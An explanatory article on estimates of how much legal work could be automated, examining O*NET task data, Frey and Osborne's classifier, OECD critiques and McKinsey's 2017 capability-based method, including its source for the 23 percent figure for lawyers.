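# How Much of a Lawyer's Work Could Be Automated? Task-Based Estimates and the McKinsey Global Institute Method

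## What "automatable work time" means and the data behind it

Since about 2013, economists and consultants have published estimates of how much of each occupation's work machines could do. Most break an occupation into tasks, such as drafting a contract, judge whether technology could perform each one, and add up the results into a percentage. Few of the researchers meant that percentage as a forecast of lost jobs, though readers often take it as one.

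Lawyers are a useful example because estimates for them vary widely. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, reported that already demonstrated technology could do work that takes up 23 percent of a lawyer's time. The same year, the law professor Dana Remus and the economist Frank Levy used law firms' bills to estimate the share at 13 percent. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44 percent of the tasks in legal work.

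These estimates conflict less than they seem to. McKinsey's analysts estimated how much work time technology could automate in principle, while Remus and Levy estimated how many hours firms would save by using existing software. The Goldman Sachs economists counted tasks instead of time, and they wrote after language models could draft a passable contract, which no software could do in 2017.

### O*NET, the common source

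Most American estimates start from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database that the North Carolina Department of Commerce develops with a grant from the US Department of Labor. It covers 1,016 occupational titles and has full data for 923 of them. Each full profile includes task statements, which are short sentences about what people in that occupation do. O*NET contains more than 19,000 of these statements.

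Each task statement belongs to one occupation, which makes it awkward to compare tasks across occupations. The database therefore links the statements to work activities, which are more general descriptions that several occupations can share. It groups over 2,000 detailed work activities into 325 intermediate ones, and those into 41 generalized ones, such as "Getting Information". The detailed level is convenient for estimating automation because a small team can score 2,000 activities much more easily than 19,000 task statements.

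A search for "legal" in O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* returns nine tasks and eleven detailed work activities for lawyers. O*NET's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* page lists twelve tasks. The table sets some of these side by side, grouped by kind of work (the grouping is not O*NET's).

| Kind of work | Lawyers | Paralegals and legal assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Draft and review wills, deeds, patent applications, leases and contracts | Prepare, edit or review briefs, pleadings, wills and contracts |
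| Research | Examine legal records; use precedent to analyze how a case may turn out | Investigate the facts and law of a case; gather statutes, decisions and articles |
| Clients | Advise on transactions, liability, and whether to sue | Meet clients and other professionals to discuss a case |
| Courts | Prepare briefs and file appeals | File pleadings, organize trial exhibits, call witnesses to hearings |
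| Office | Supervise legal assistants | Coordinate the office; keep the law library up to date |

The two columns look alike, and the overlap is even greater at the level of work activities. At least five of the paralegals' detailed work activities also appear for lawyers, including "Research relevant legal materials to aid decision making" and, more surprisingly, "Represent the interests of clients in legal proceedings". A researcher who gives each detailed activity a single score will score lawyers and paralegals the same on these five. Any difference between the two occupations has to come from their other activities or from how much time each group spends on each activity.

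Lawyers' remaining tasks include negotiating contracts, selecting jurors, arguing motions before a judge and probating wills, and few lawyers do all of them. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, a task stays on an occupation's list if its relevance rating is at least 25 percent. Before release 29.0 of the database, the minimum was 10 percent. Relevance is the share of respondents who count the task as part of their job, so the lawyer profile can include a task that three in four lawyers don't do.

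Relevance is one of three ratings in O*NET's *Task Ratings* file, along with importance and frequency. The file covers 911 occupations and has 165,780 rows, nine for each of 18,420 tasks. Importance and relevance have one row each. The other seven rows give the percentage of respondents who chose each frequency listed in O*NET's *Task Categories*, from "Yearly or less" through "Daily" to "Hourly or more".

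None of the nine O*NET figures is a number of hours. A litigator who spends three weeks in trial once a year and a colleague who signs one renewal form a year would both tick "Yearly or less." Anyone who wants time weights, the share of working hours that goes to each task, has to infer them by assuming a length for each occurrence, using the importance rating as a proxy for time, or turning to another record such as a firm's invoices. Any share of working time computed from O*NET alone therefore includes a guess about how people spend their day, before any estimate of what machines can do.

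### From tasks to a percentage

The arithmetic is simple. For an occupation with n tasks, the automatable share A is

A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each w is a task's time weight and each s its automatability score, a number between 0 (a machine can do none of it) and 1 (a machine can do it all). The time weights add up to 1, so A also falls between 0 and 1. Researchers differ over what s stands for. It can be the fraction of a task that a machine could handle, or a bare yes or no, and some authors use a probability that automation is feasible, which is a different thing again.

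Take a lawyer with only three tasks. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Task | Time weight (w) | Automatability score (s) | w × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting contracts | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Legal research | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Advising clients and negotiating | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.33 |

The result is 33 percent of working time. Different scoring or weighting would change this figure even if the researcher's view of the technology stayed the same. If she scored each task only yes or no, counting 0.5 or more as a yes, drafting and research would count in full, advising would count as zero, and the total would be 40 percent. If she had no data on time and weighted the three tasks equally, the total would be the average of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, which is 50 percent.

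Time weights matter most when task scores differ widely. If this lawyer shifted 10 percent of her week from time with clients to research, her automatable share would rise from 33 to 40 percent, because client time is scored 0.1 and research 0.8. Lawyers who do different work can therefore have very different automatable shares, and a single figure for the whole profession averages over them.

### Capability, exposure, adoption and employment

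Confusion over these estimates usually comes from mixing up four quantities. The formula can give either of the first two, depending on how the researcher defines s, but calculating the other two requires much more information.

McKinsey uses "technical automation potential" to mean the share of working time spent on activities that could be automated by adapting demonstrated technology. An activity counts even if no one has built the adapted product or checked whether it would cost less than a lawyer.

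Exposure is a looser measure that counts any task AI could do or speed up, whether or not the worker stays in charge. Software that halves the time it takes to draft a lease makes lease drafting an exposed task, even if a lawyer still drafts every lease. Economists call that kind of use augmentation. With the same technology and time weights, an exposure figure will normally be higher than a figure for full replacement, so a reader who compares the two directly may conclude that the technology has improved when only the definition has changed.

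Adoption is how much lawyers and their firms actually use the technology. It depends on price, habit, what clients will accept, and professional rules about confidentiality and supervision. Task lists don't include these factors.

Employment is the outcome least directly tied to the formula. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm of 100 lawyers could automate 30 percent of its hours and in practice automates half of that. It then needs 85 lawyers for the same work. If it passes the saving on to clients and lower fees bring in 18 percent more work, it needs about 100 again. If fees stay the same and no new work comes in, 15 lawyers may lose their jobs. The technical automation potential is 30 percent in both cases.

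### From whole jobs to tasks

In the 1990s, economists usually explained the effect of computers on wages through education. Firms that bought computers hired more graduates, so economists concluded that computers favored skilled workers. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, objected that this only labeled the correlation. To find out what computers do that makes graduates more valuable, they proposed looking at work from a "machine's-eye" view, as a series of tasks. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, later defined a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks.

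Autor and colleagues called a task "routine" if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit programmed instructions, as with a bookkeeper's calculations or monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. Nonroutine tasks, such as driving through city traffic, solving novel problems, and forming persuasive arguments, were those whose rules people could not state well enough for a programmer to write down. Computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in nonroutine ones. One of the paper's examples of the latter is the use of comprehensive bibliographic searches to improve the quality of legal research.

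The paper has a small model behind this, in which output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

L_R is routine labor, L_N is nonroutine labor, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers and routine labor are in the same bracket, so one can replace the other. As computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them, and the wage for routine work falls with the price. Nonroutine labor multiplies the bracket. With β at one half, quadrupling routine input doubles the value of an additional hour of nonroutine work. In this model, a lawyer's time becomes more valuable per hour when her searches cost almost nothing, at least as long as computers can't do her own part of the job.

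To test the idea, they matched job descriptions from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O*NET's predecessor, with census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s onward while nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest. Those same industries showed only small and statistically insignificant shifts in the 1960s, before computers spread. When the task changes were converted into demand for education, the model could account for 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same, so treating an occupation as a fixed set of tasks can miss large changes in the work.

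The boundary was weak because it described only software that people write rule by rule. Programs that learn from examples do not need anyone to state the rules, and by 2013 they were already recognizing handwriting and steering cars. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started from this and argued that with enough data machines could do almost any task that does not run into one of three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They expected legal writing to be automated soon, but not the work of persuading people.

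Their method mixed judgment and statistics. They worked with a group of machine learning researchers and drew on a workshop at Oxford. They picked the 70 occupations they felt most confident about, read the O*NET tasks and job description for each, and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could perform the tasks, given enough data. They labeled an occupation 1 if they considered all of its tasks automatable and 0 otherwise.

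To extend these labels to 702 occupations, they described each occupation by nine O*NET ratings representing the bottlenecks. Three concerned the body (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space), two concerned creativity (originality, fine arts), and four concerned social skills (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others). They then used a Gaussian process classifier, a program that learns from labeled cases how to label new ones, to estimate the probability of a 1 for every occupation. This type of classifier gives similar probabilities to occupations with similar ratings, and its estimates move toward one half for occupations unlike any of the 70.

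Frey and Osborne called a probability of automation above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk. By that measure, 47 percent of US employment in 2010 was at high risk, 19 percent at medium and 33 percent at low. Their data covered about 138 million jobs, so roughly 65 million were at high risk, and they thought machines could take these over "perhaps over the next decade or two".

The appendix ranks all 702 occupations, and the legal ones are scattered across nearly the whole range.

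| Occupation | Hand label | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0 | 0.035 |
| Arbitrators, mediators and conciliators | none | 0.06 |
| Judges and magistrates | 0 | 0.40 |
| Judicial law clerks | 1 | 0.41 |
| Court reporters | none | 0.50 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 1 | 0.94 |
| Legal secretaries | none | 0.98 |
| Title examiners, abstractors and searchers | none | 0.99 |

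The 0.035 for lawyers is the probability that a machine could do all of a lawyer's work, not the share of the work it could do. The paper doesn't estimate that share, and it states that its estimates miss any change that only frees a worker's time for other tasks. It predicts that computerized legal research will complement lawyers in the medium term, much as paralegals' work already did.

The scores for lawyers and paralegals are also not independent findings. Both were among the 70 occupations that the researchers labeled by hand, 0 for lawyers and 1 for paralegals, and the classifier gave them scores close to those labels. But judges and judicial law clerks, who had been given opposite labels, scored 0.40 and 0.41. Apparently the model's nine ratings of dexterity, creativity and social skill do not separate a judge from the clerk who helps with the judge's research. Lawyers look safe in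 this model because they negotiate and persuade. None of the nine ratings covers reading, writing or legal knowledge, which is an odd omission for an occupation that spends so much of its day on documents.

Frey and Osborne tested their classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 hand-labeled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier averaged 0.894, against 0.827 for a simpler linear model. This is good evidence that the hand labels followed a pattern in the O*NET ratings, but it is no evidence that the labels were right, because the classifier would have scored just as well if the experts had been consistently too optimistic about driverless trucks.

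Frey and Osborne gave paralegals a score of 0.94 in 2013, but a high score does not necessarily mean job losses. In 2023, the United States had 366,200 paralegals and legal assistants, and the government projection on their O*NET page was that employment would grow by 1 to 2 percent over the following decade. Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they left wages, regulation and public resistance out of their model.

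Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) raised a different objection in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. They argued that treating whole occupations as automatable probably overstates the risk, since the occupations that Frey and Osborne put at high risk often still contain many tasks that are hard to automate. Two people with the same job title may also do quite different work. Arntz and colleagues therefore estimated the risk job by job, from what individual workers reported doing, and found that 9 percent of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

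The same occupations can produce 47 percent or 9 percent, depending on whether workers are scored by occupation or individually. In a hypothetical group of 100 paralegals, Frey and Osborne's method gives everyone 0.94, so all 100 count as high risk. If each were asked about their own work, perhaps 20 would report spending nearly all their time filing and searching records (the split is invented). The other 80 would also meet clients, prepare witnesses or run the office, enough to bring them below the cutoff. The high-risk count would drop from 100 to 20, even though filing is judged equally automatable in both cases.

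The low figure may understate the risk. Workers may describe their jobs as more varied than they are, and employers can reorganize work. If two paralegals each spend half the week on filing, the firm can automate the filing and keep one of them, but a person-by-person estimate would count both jobs as safe. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini reached a figure in between in a 2018 working paper for the same organization. They kept Frey and Osborne's general method but let tasks vary between individuals, and estimated that about 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries were at high risk. The technology site GeekWire reported that the paper's figure for Slovakia was 33 percent.

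All of these researchers counted jobs above a cutoff. A lawyer who could hand 23 percent of her hours to a machine falls well below any such cutoff, so she isn't counted in the 47 percent, the 14 percent or the 9 percent. Including her hours means dropping the cutoff and adding up time, as McKinsey's analysts did in 2017. The slides in *A future that works* (Kane, 2017) divide about 800 occupations into 2,000 distinct work activities, each with its own list of the human capabilities it requires.

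## How McKinsey built its 2017 estimate

McKinsey published the full report behind those slides in January 2017, under the same title. Its analysts built two models. The first estimates technical automation potential, based on the technology available at the time. The second estimates how many years employers would need to adopt that technology. The report's best-known figure, 46 percent of working time in the United States, and the 23 percent for lawyers both come from the first model alone.

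The first model uses scores for how well a person must perform on various abilities to do each activity, scores for how well machines perform on the same abilities, and the working time each activity takes. McKinsey's analysts assigned both sets of scores themselves. The working-time figures start from public data, but it is harder to follow how McKinsey got from that data to the final figures.

### Eighteen capabilities

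McKinsey used O*NET's detailed work activities, which by Kane's count covered 820 occupations. Retail salespeople, for example, greet customers, answer questions about products, demonstrate them, process sales and clean the work area. An activity like "greet customers" cannot be compared directly with what a machine can do, so the analysts listed the human capabilities each activity requires, choosing from a set of 18 in five groups.

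| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Sensory perception | Sensory perception |
| Cognitive | Retrieving information; recognizing known patterns; generating novel patterns; logical reasoning and problem solving; optimizing and planning; creativity; articulating or displaying output; coordinating with multiple agents |
| Natural language processing | Generating language; understanding language |
| Social and emotional | Sensing; reasoning; output |
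| Physical | Fine motor skills; gross motor skills; navigation; mobility |

The social and emotional entries are steps in a single process. A lawyer who notices that a client is frightened is sensing, one who works out what the client needs to hear is reasoning, and the reassuring tone is the output. Recognizing known patterns means sorting things into existing categories, as when a lawyer marks an email as privileged, while generating novel patterns means coming up with the categories.

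For work done mostly with documents, this list is a clear improvement on Frey and Osborne's nine ratings because it includes language. It omits legal knowledge, though that may not matter much, since machines store knowledge easily. It also omits accountability for the advice, which is part of what a client pays a licensed lawyer for. McKinsey treated regulation and public acceptance as factors that slow adoption, so they do not lower the technical figure.

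For every activity, the analysts rated each capability at one of four levels: not required, below the human median, at the median, or in the top quartile. Because the top level covers everyone above the 75th percentile, a lawyer who negotiates slightly better than three quarters of people gets the same rating as one of the best negotiators in the country, and a machine that reached that threshold would be rated equal to both.

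### Scoring activities by their titles

Rating 2,000 activities on 18 capabilities requires 36,000 scores, too many to discuss one by one. The analysts therefore wrote an algorithm that assigned capability levels based on keywords in each activity's title, then corrected the results by hand. As a hypothetical example, the algorithm might assign the top level of social and emotional reasoning to an activity with "negotiate" in its title, and a below-median level of fine motor skills to one with "file."

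*Four fundamentals of workplace automation* (Chui, Manyika and Miremadi, November 2015), which presented interim results from the same project, described another adjustment. The researchers changed the required levels for occupations whose work takes place in unpredictable settings. Lifting a crate in a warehouse and lifting a patient at home may both need gross motor skills, but a patient may move while being lifted.

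Scoring activities by title takes little work and is consistent, because the same word gets the same score in every occupation. But a title gives little detail. "Represent the interests of clients in legal proceedings" has one set of scores, although it covers both an uncontested name change and a six-week patent trial. Paralegals share the activity and therefore the scores, though a paralegal who represents a client in court, where the rules allow it, is usually doing something much simpler.

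Manual correction helps with scores that look absurd, but it is less likely to catch plausible errors, because nobody has a reason to question them. One way to find such errors would be to ask practicing lawyers to score their own list of activities without seeing the algorithm's answers, and then count the disagreements. Frey and Osborne's method had no such check either.

### What counted as demonstrated technology

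The analysts rated technology on the same four-level scale. Chui and colleagues defined "currently demonstrated technologies" as those that had already shown, in a product on sale or a research project, the performance and reliability needed to automate at least one of the 18 capabilities. A robot hand that worked only in a university laboratory could therefore raise the rating for fine motor skills.

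This standard is sensible for an estimate of potential, since products usually appear some years after laboratory demonstrations. But it makes the rating depend on which demonstrations the analysts considered representative. To show that machines could already match the median person, Chui and colleagues pointed to Quill, a Narrative Science program that turned raw data into written reports within seconds. They also mentioned Amazon's Kiva warehouse robots, which filled orders about four times as fast as the company's previous system, and IBM's Watson, which suggested treatments from the medical literature.

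Quill's reports were fluent, and readers would have taken them for a person's work, but summarizing a table of figures is a narrow kind of writing. A lawyer's letter advising a client to settle also needs language generation, and the scale has a single entry for both. If machines are rated at the median level for language generation because of Quill, that rating applies to the letter too, and any difference between the two tasks has to be recorded under another capability, such as reasoning or understanding.

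With these ratings, McKinsey also dropped the limit on automation that Autor and colleagues had set in 2003. Chui and colleagues argued that work resting on tacit knowledge was now open to automation too. They used the ratings to decide whether a given activity could be automated, and based them on interviews with experts and McKinsey's own analysis.

McKinsey chose the experts, and a different panel might have rated machines' abilities differently, especially in language. According to the 2017 report, the firm's partners fund the institute's research, and no business, government or other institution commissioned it. But McKinsey has its own stake in the results, because it advises companies on automation. Chui and colleagues wrote that the benefits of automating business processes were typically three to ten times the cost, and they ended by urging executives to work out where and how much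 to invest. None of this shows that anyone inflated a score, but it is a reason to publish the scores so that people with other interests can check them.

### One missing capability is enough

The analysts then compared the two sets of levels. An activity counted as automatable only if machines reached the required level on every capability it needed. In the notation used earlier for the automatability score, where R is the level an activity requires on capability k and T is the level technology has reached,

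s = 1 if T_k ≥ R_k for all 18 capabilities, and s = 0 otherwise

McKinsey scored each activity as either fully automatable or not automatable at all. For example, suppose that "Research relevant legal materials to aid decision making" requires a median level of information retrieval, pattern recognition and language understanding (these levels are invented), and that machines exceed the median on the first two. McKinsey rated machines below the median on language understanding at the time, so every hour a lawyer spends on this activity would count as not automatable, even if software runs the search, ranks the cases and saves her most of the afternoon.

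The more capabilities a typical activity needs, the stricter the rule is. Kane's slides give, for each capability, the share of US working time spent on activities that require it at the median level or higher. The two most used are recognizing known patterns and generating language, and the two largest shares are 67 and 46 percent. Thirteen of the 18 capabilities have shares of 17 percent or less. The 18 shares add up to 349 percent, so an average hour of work requires about three and a half capabilities at the median level or higher. Machines have to match all of them at once, along with any that the activity needs at a lower level.

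Under a rule like this, one weak capability can keep many activities from counting as automatable. In the 2015 article, Chui and colleagues estimated that machines could automate 45 percent of work activities with technology already demonstrated, and another 13 percent if they understood language as well as the median person. Language understanding must have been the only obstacle for that 13 percent, because an activity with a second obstacle would still fail. Activities that needed top-quartile language understanding, which may include a good deal of legal work, would have failed too.

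That also shows how much the headline estimate depends on a single rating. If the expert panel had judged the machines of 2015 to be already at the median, the estimate would have been 58 percent, even with the same activities, hours and other ratings.

The rule may be too strict in some ways and too generous in others. It is too strict in assuming that a machine must do an activity the way a person does. The analysts set the required levels by how people now perform the work. The airport check-in kiosks that open Chui and colleagues' article illustrate the problem. A clerk listens to passengers, reads their mood and answers them. A kiosk has them touch a screen instead, so scoring based on the clerk would have rated the job as beyond the machine's abilities. Something similar can happen in law when a company replaces individually negotiated leases with a standard form and no longer needs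 a person or a machine to negotiate.

The rule is too generous because it can count an activity as automatable when the necessary capabilities exist only in separate machines. One laboratory may have a system that recognizes patterns well and another a system that writes clear prose, while no one has a system that can do both in the same legal matter. McKinsey's definition required only that each technology had demonstrated one or more capabilities. McKinsey accounts for the years needed to combine them only in its adoption model, so an activity can count toward the 46 percent before anyone knows whether the combination works.

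### From activities to hours

The sum also needs a time weight for each activity in each occupation, which O*NET's ratings do not supply directly. Chui and colleagues cite O*NET's 2014 database and McKinsey's analysis for the share of time that machines could automate. Kane cites McKinsey's analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government agency that counts workers and wages in each occupation. Neither the article nor the slides explain how the analysts turned O*NET's ratings into hours.

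The rule for estimating how long each activity takes can matter a good deal for one occupation. Suppose a lawyer's only work is reviewing documents for an hour on each of 250 working days and spending 120 hours in one trial a year. An analyst who assumes that every occurrence of an activity takes the same time would assign document review 250/251 of her time, so nearly all of her work would look automatable if a machine could review documents. By her actual hours, the share is 68 percent. In an estimate for the whole economy, some of these errors cancel, because automatable work may get too much weight in one occupation and too little in another, but they can't cancel this way in an estimate for lawyers alone.

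The 2017 report measures automation potential by time, so an activity that millions of people spend hours on each day counts for far more than one that a handful of specialists do once a month. Chui and colleagues' chart of occupations also uses the percentage of time spent on activities that technology could automate, although their figure of 45 percent "of the activities individuals are paid to perform" could be misread as 900 of the 2,000 activities.

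### How the parts add up to 46 percent

The 2017 report sorts the activities into seven categories. For each, it gives the share of all US working time spent on it and the share of that time that technology could automate. Multiplying the two shares for each category and adding the results reproduces the headline estimate.

| Category of activity | Share of working time | Automatable share | Contribution to the total |
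|---|---|---|---|
| Managing and developing people | 7% | 9% | 0.6 |
| Applying expertise to decisions, planning and creative work | 14% | 18% | 2.5 |
| Interfacing with customers, clients and other stakeholders | 16% | 20% | 3.2 |
| Physical work in unpredictable settings | 12% | 26% | 3.1 |
| Collecting data | 17% | 64% | 10.9 |
| Processing data | 16% | 69% | 11.0 |
| Physical work in predictable settings | 18% | 81% | 14.6 |
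| Total | 100% | | 46.0 |

The last three categories take up 51 percent of working time and account for about four fifths of the 46 points. Each has an automatable share of at least 64 percent, while none of the other four exceeds 26 percent, so an occupation's figure depends mostly on how much of its time goes to the last three.

Predictability makes the largest difference for physical work. Machines could take over 81 percent of the time spent on predictable physical work, such as packing identical boxes on a line, but 26 percent of the time spent on unpredictable physical work, such as repairing a roof in bad weather. The two kinds of work can involve similar movements. Chui and colleagues' adjustment for unpredictable settings probably explains part of the gap.

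Leaving out the physical categories makes the average for the economy easier to compare with the figure for lawyers. The other five categories take up 70 percent of US working time, and machines could automate about 40 percent of that time. This average covers office activities across the economy, from payroll entry to strategy. The low figure for lawyers implies that they spend a smaller share of their time than other workers on collecting and processing data, or that the analysts scored lawyers' versions of those activities as harder to automate.

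The headline estimate is not very sensitive to errors in the hours. If the analysts had overstated the time Americans spend on collecting and on processing data by five percentage points each, and those ten points should have been split equally between expertise and dealing with stakeholders, the total would drop from 46 to about 41 percent. For a single occupation near 23 percent, the same mistake would reduce the estimate by about a fifth.

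### Occupations, sectors and countries

McKinsey reported in its public summaries that fewer than 5 percent of occupations could be fully automated, and that at least 30 percent of activities could be automated in about 60 percent of occupations. Kane charts the full distribution of occupations by the share of their activities that could be automated.

| Automatable share of the occupation's work | Share of the 820 occupations |
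|---|---|
| All of it | 1% |
| More than 90% | 8% |
| More than 70% | 26% |
| More than 50% | 42% |
| More than 30% | 62% |
| More than 20% | 73% |
| More than 10% | 91% |

"Fewer than 5 percent" was a cautious way to describe the share of occupations that could be fully automated, which was 1 percent, or about eight occupations. These include sewing machine operators and people who grade and sort farm products. Psychiatrists and legislators are at the other end of the scale. Lawyers are among the 11 percent of occupations in which between 20 and 30 percent of work time could be automated.

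The first row looks odd next to the 47 percent of US employment that Frey and Osborne put at high risk. McKinsey's analysts assessed each activity and found almost no occupation in which every activity could be automated. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Frey and Osborne looked a decade or two ahead and counted workers, while the McKinsey chart counts occupations equally, however many people work in each. But most of the gap probably arises because Frey and Osborne judged occupations as a whole, the practice to which Arntz and colleagues had objected.

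Pay was a weak predictor of how much of a job could be automated. Chui and colleagues fitted a straight line to wages and automatable time across US occupations and found that wages accounted for 19 percent of the variation (r² = 0.19). They estimated that activities taking more than 20 percent of a chief executive's time, such as reviewing status reports and preparing staff assignments, could be automated. Very little of the work of landscapers and home health aides, who earn far less, could be. They described lawyers as people whose work machines would extend, and noted that lawyers already used text mining in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the parties exchange evidence, to search thousands of documents for the ones that deserved closer reading.

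In Kane's slides, accommodation and food services has the highest rate of any sector, at 73 percent, and education has the lowest, at 27 percent. The rate for professional services, which includes law firms under the government's industry classification, is 35 percent. That figure covers everyone who works in the sector, including accountants, engineers, secretaries and receptionists, so it is not a rate for lawyers.

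The report estimated that about 50 percent of working time worldwide could be automated. The estimate covers 46 countries with roughly 80 percent of the global labor force, and McKinsey used its analysis of the United States as the template for the other 45. This method will give inaccurate results for occupations that have similar names to American ones but combine the work differently. A lawyer in a country without pretrial discovery, for instance, has far fewer documents to sort than an American litigator. The global figure is therefore less reliable than the American one.

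### Who can check the result

Anyone can repeat the last multiplication, as the table of seven categories does, but not the steps before it, because McKinsey did not publish the capability scores for individual activities. Without those scores, an outsider cannot test how changing a rating would affect the estimate, or find out which of the lawyers' activities failed and on which capability.

*Automation and artificial intelligence*, a later report from the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, examined how automation would affect American jobs and places. It used McKinsey's data for the automatable share of each occupation's tasks, so it does not independently support McKinsey's estimate. Mark Muro, one of the Brookings researchers, explained in an interview published by Brookings (2019) that McKinsey had provided the probabilities and that the two organizations had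 worked together before. Brookings could add a good deal about which regions and groups of workers would feel the change, but any errors in McKinsey's scores would carry over into Brookings' results.

The 2015 article is not an independent check on the 2017 estimate, because the same team produced both using the same 18 capabilities and much the same activities. As expected, the figures are almost identical. The 2015 article gives 45 percent for the whole economy, against 46 percent in 2017, and both give "fewer than 5 percent" and "about 60 percent" for occupations.

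At least one component of the estimate seems to have changed between 2015 and 2017, although the total stayed stable. In 2015 Chui and colleagues reported that 29 percent of work activities required sensing emotions at a median level. None of the 18 shares in Kane's 2017 slides is 29 percent. They jump from 17 percent to 35, so the share for emotional sensing must be well below or well above the 2015 figure. The analysts may have rescored the activities, or they may have changed the definition, since the 2017 chart covers "median or higher" and the 2015 sentence mentions only the median. Under the all-capabilities rule, a change of this size can leave the total nearly the same if the affected activities also fail on another capability, such as creativity or language understanding. An outsider with the scores could quickly check whether this happened.

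### The adoption model

Technical potential does not show when employers would automate the work, so McKinsey's analysts built a second model to estimate the timing. It starts with the same 18 capabilities. Where machines could not yet perform a capability at the level an activity required, the analysts asked experts when technology would reach that level, and used an early and a late answer to form two scenarios.

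Once a machine has all the capabilities for an activity, the model adds time to develop a product. It then assumes that employers start to adopt the technology when it costs no more than the workers who do the same job, so the date differs between countries because wages do. As an invented example, suppose a system costs $30 for each hour of work it replaces and gets 8 percent cheaper every year, while wages rise by 2 percent. The system becomes cheaper than workers who earn $20 an hour after about four years, and cheaper than workers who earn $5 after about 17. It is cheaper than a lawyer who earns $70 an hour from the first day. In high-wage occupations, the cost comparison therefore rarely delays adoption, and the timing depends on the technology, on development and on the model's last step.

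That step is diffusion, since employers do not all buy a cheaper technology in the year it becomes available. McKinsey used the Bass diffusion model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast first purchases of durable consumer goods. Its assumption is that people adopt something new partly on its own merits and partly because others already have it. If F is the share of eventual users who have adopted, then the chance that one of the remaining users adopts in the next short interval is proportional to

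p + qF

where p measures the pull of the product itself and q the pull of imitation. Early on F is close to zero and only p matters. As F grows, imitation takes over and adoption speeds up, until few people are left to persuade. Starting from zero, the share at time t is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

This S-shaped curve reaches one half at t = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q). From the history of earlier technologies, McKinsey's analysts concluded that reaching half adoption takes between 5 and 16 years. Values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.5 give about five and a half years, and p = 0.01 with q = 0.18 gives nearly 16. After five years, 43 percent of eventual users have adopted on the first curve and 8 percent on the second.

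The historical range is biased because it leaves out technologies that never reached half adoption, which makes diffusion look surer than it is. The range may also overstate how long software takes to spread. Chui and colleagues expected industries where automation is mostly software to capture its value much faster and at far lower cost than industries that need heavy equipment or work under strict safety rules. Legal automation is mostly software, but law's professional rules make it resemble the second group.

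In the model's results for all activities and countries, about half of today's work activities are automated by around 2055. McKinsey's analysts added that this could happen 20 years earlier or later, giving a range of 2035 to 2075. Kane's slide on the subject is headed with a warning that adoption will take decades and that its timing is very uncertain.

The report gives two estimates of about half, which are easy to confuse. The first is the share of work that technology demonstrated by 2017 could do if someone adapted it, 46 percent in the United States and about 50 percent worldwide. The second is the share that employers will actually have automated by 2055, partly with technology that nobody had yet demonstrated in 2017. The headline "half of all work automated by 2055" roughly matches the second estimate but omits its range. The headline "robots can already do half of all work" misstates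 the first, because the technology would still have to be adapted.

McKinsey's caveats mostly concern this second model. It presented the dates as scenarios that depend on research progress, system costs, labor supply, wages, regulators and the public. Chui and colleagues had already written in 2015 that they had no definitive view of the pace, and that the risks to quality and safety remained largely undefined. They asked who would be responsible if a driverless school bus had an accident. A law firm could ask the same about an error in an automated brief.

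The effect of the dates shows most clearly in the productivity figures that the analysts derived from them. For 2015 to 2030, automation's estimated contribution ranges from 0.3 percent a year in the latest scenario to 2.2 percent in the earliest. For 2015 to 2065, Kane's slides give a contribution of 0.8 to 1.4 percent a year, compared with 0.3 percent for the steam engine between 1850 and 1910 and 0.6 percent for information technology between 1995 and 2005. According to a note, this comparison is only meant to give an order of magnitude, since "automation" covers several technologies.

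## Where the figure of 23 percent for lawyers came from

The 23 percent figure is older than the January 2017 report that journalists usually credit for it. By January 2016, McKinsey had put an interactive chart online, *Automation potential and wages for US jobs* (2016). For each of more than 750 occupations, it showed the percentage of working time that could be automated "by adapting currently demonstrated technology".

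Peter Nussey, a consultant to law firms, took the figures of 23 percent for lawyers and 69 percent for paralegals from this chart in a guest post for Legal IT Insider, a trade news site. He called McKinsey's findings interim and expected more detail later that year, so he was writing before the full report came out, probably in 2016. He also noticed that surgeons had the same 23 percent as lawyers. The two professions share almost no activities, so you can't tell from the number alone which parts of the work a machine could do.

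McKinsey's analysts changed some of their results between the chart and the final report. *Where machines could replace humans*, a 2016 McKinsey Quarterly article with further interim findings, put the automatable share of physical work at 78 percent in predictable settings and 25 percent in unpredictable ones. The final report raised these to 81 and 26 percent. The rates for managing people and applying expertise stayed at 9 and 18 percent. Lawyers do little physical work, so the revision may well have left their figure unchanged, and journalists were still quoting 23 percent after the report appeared.

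The same article gives McKinsey's estimates of how much of the work in other occupations technology could automate: 90 percent for welders, 86 percent for bookkeepers and auditing clerks in retail, 47 percent for retail salespeople and 13 percent for dental hygienists.

### A lawyer's week at McKinsey's rates

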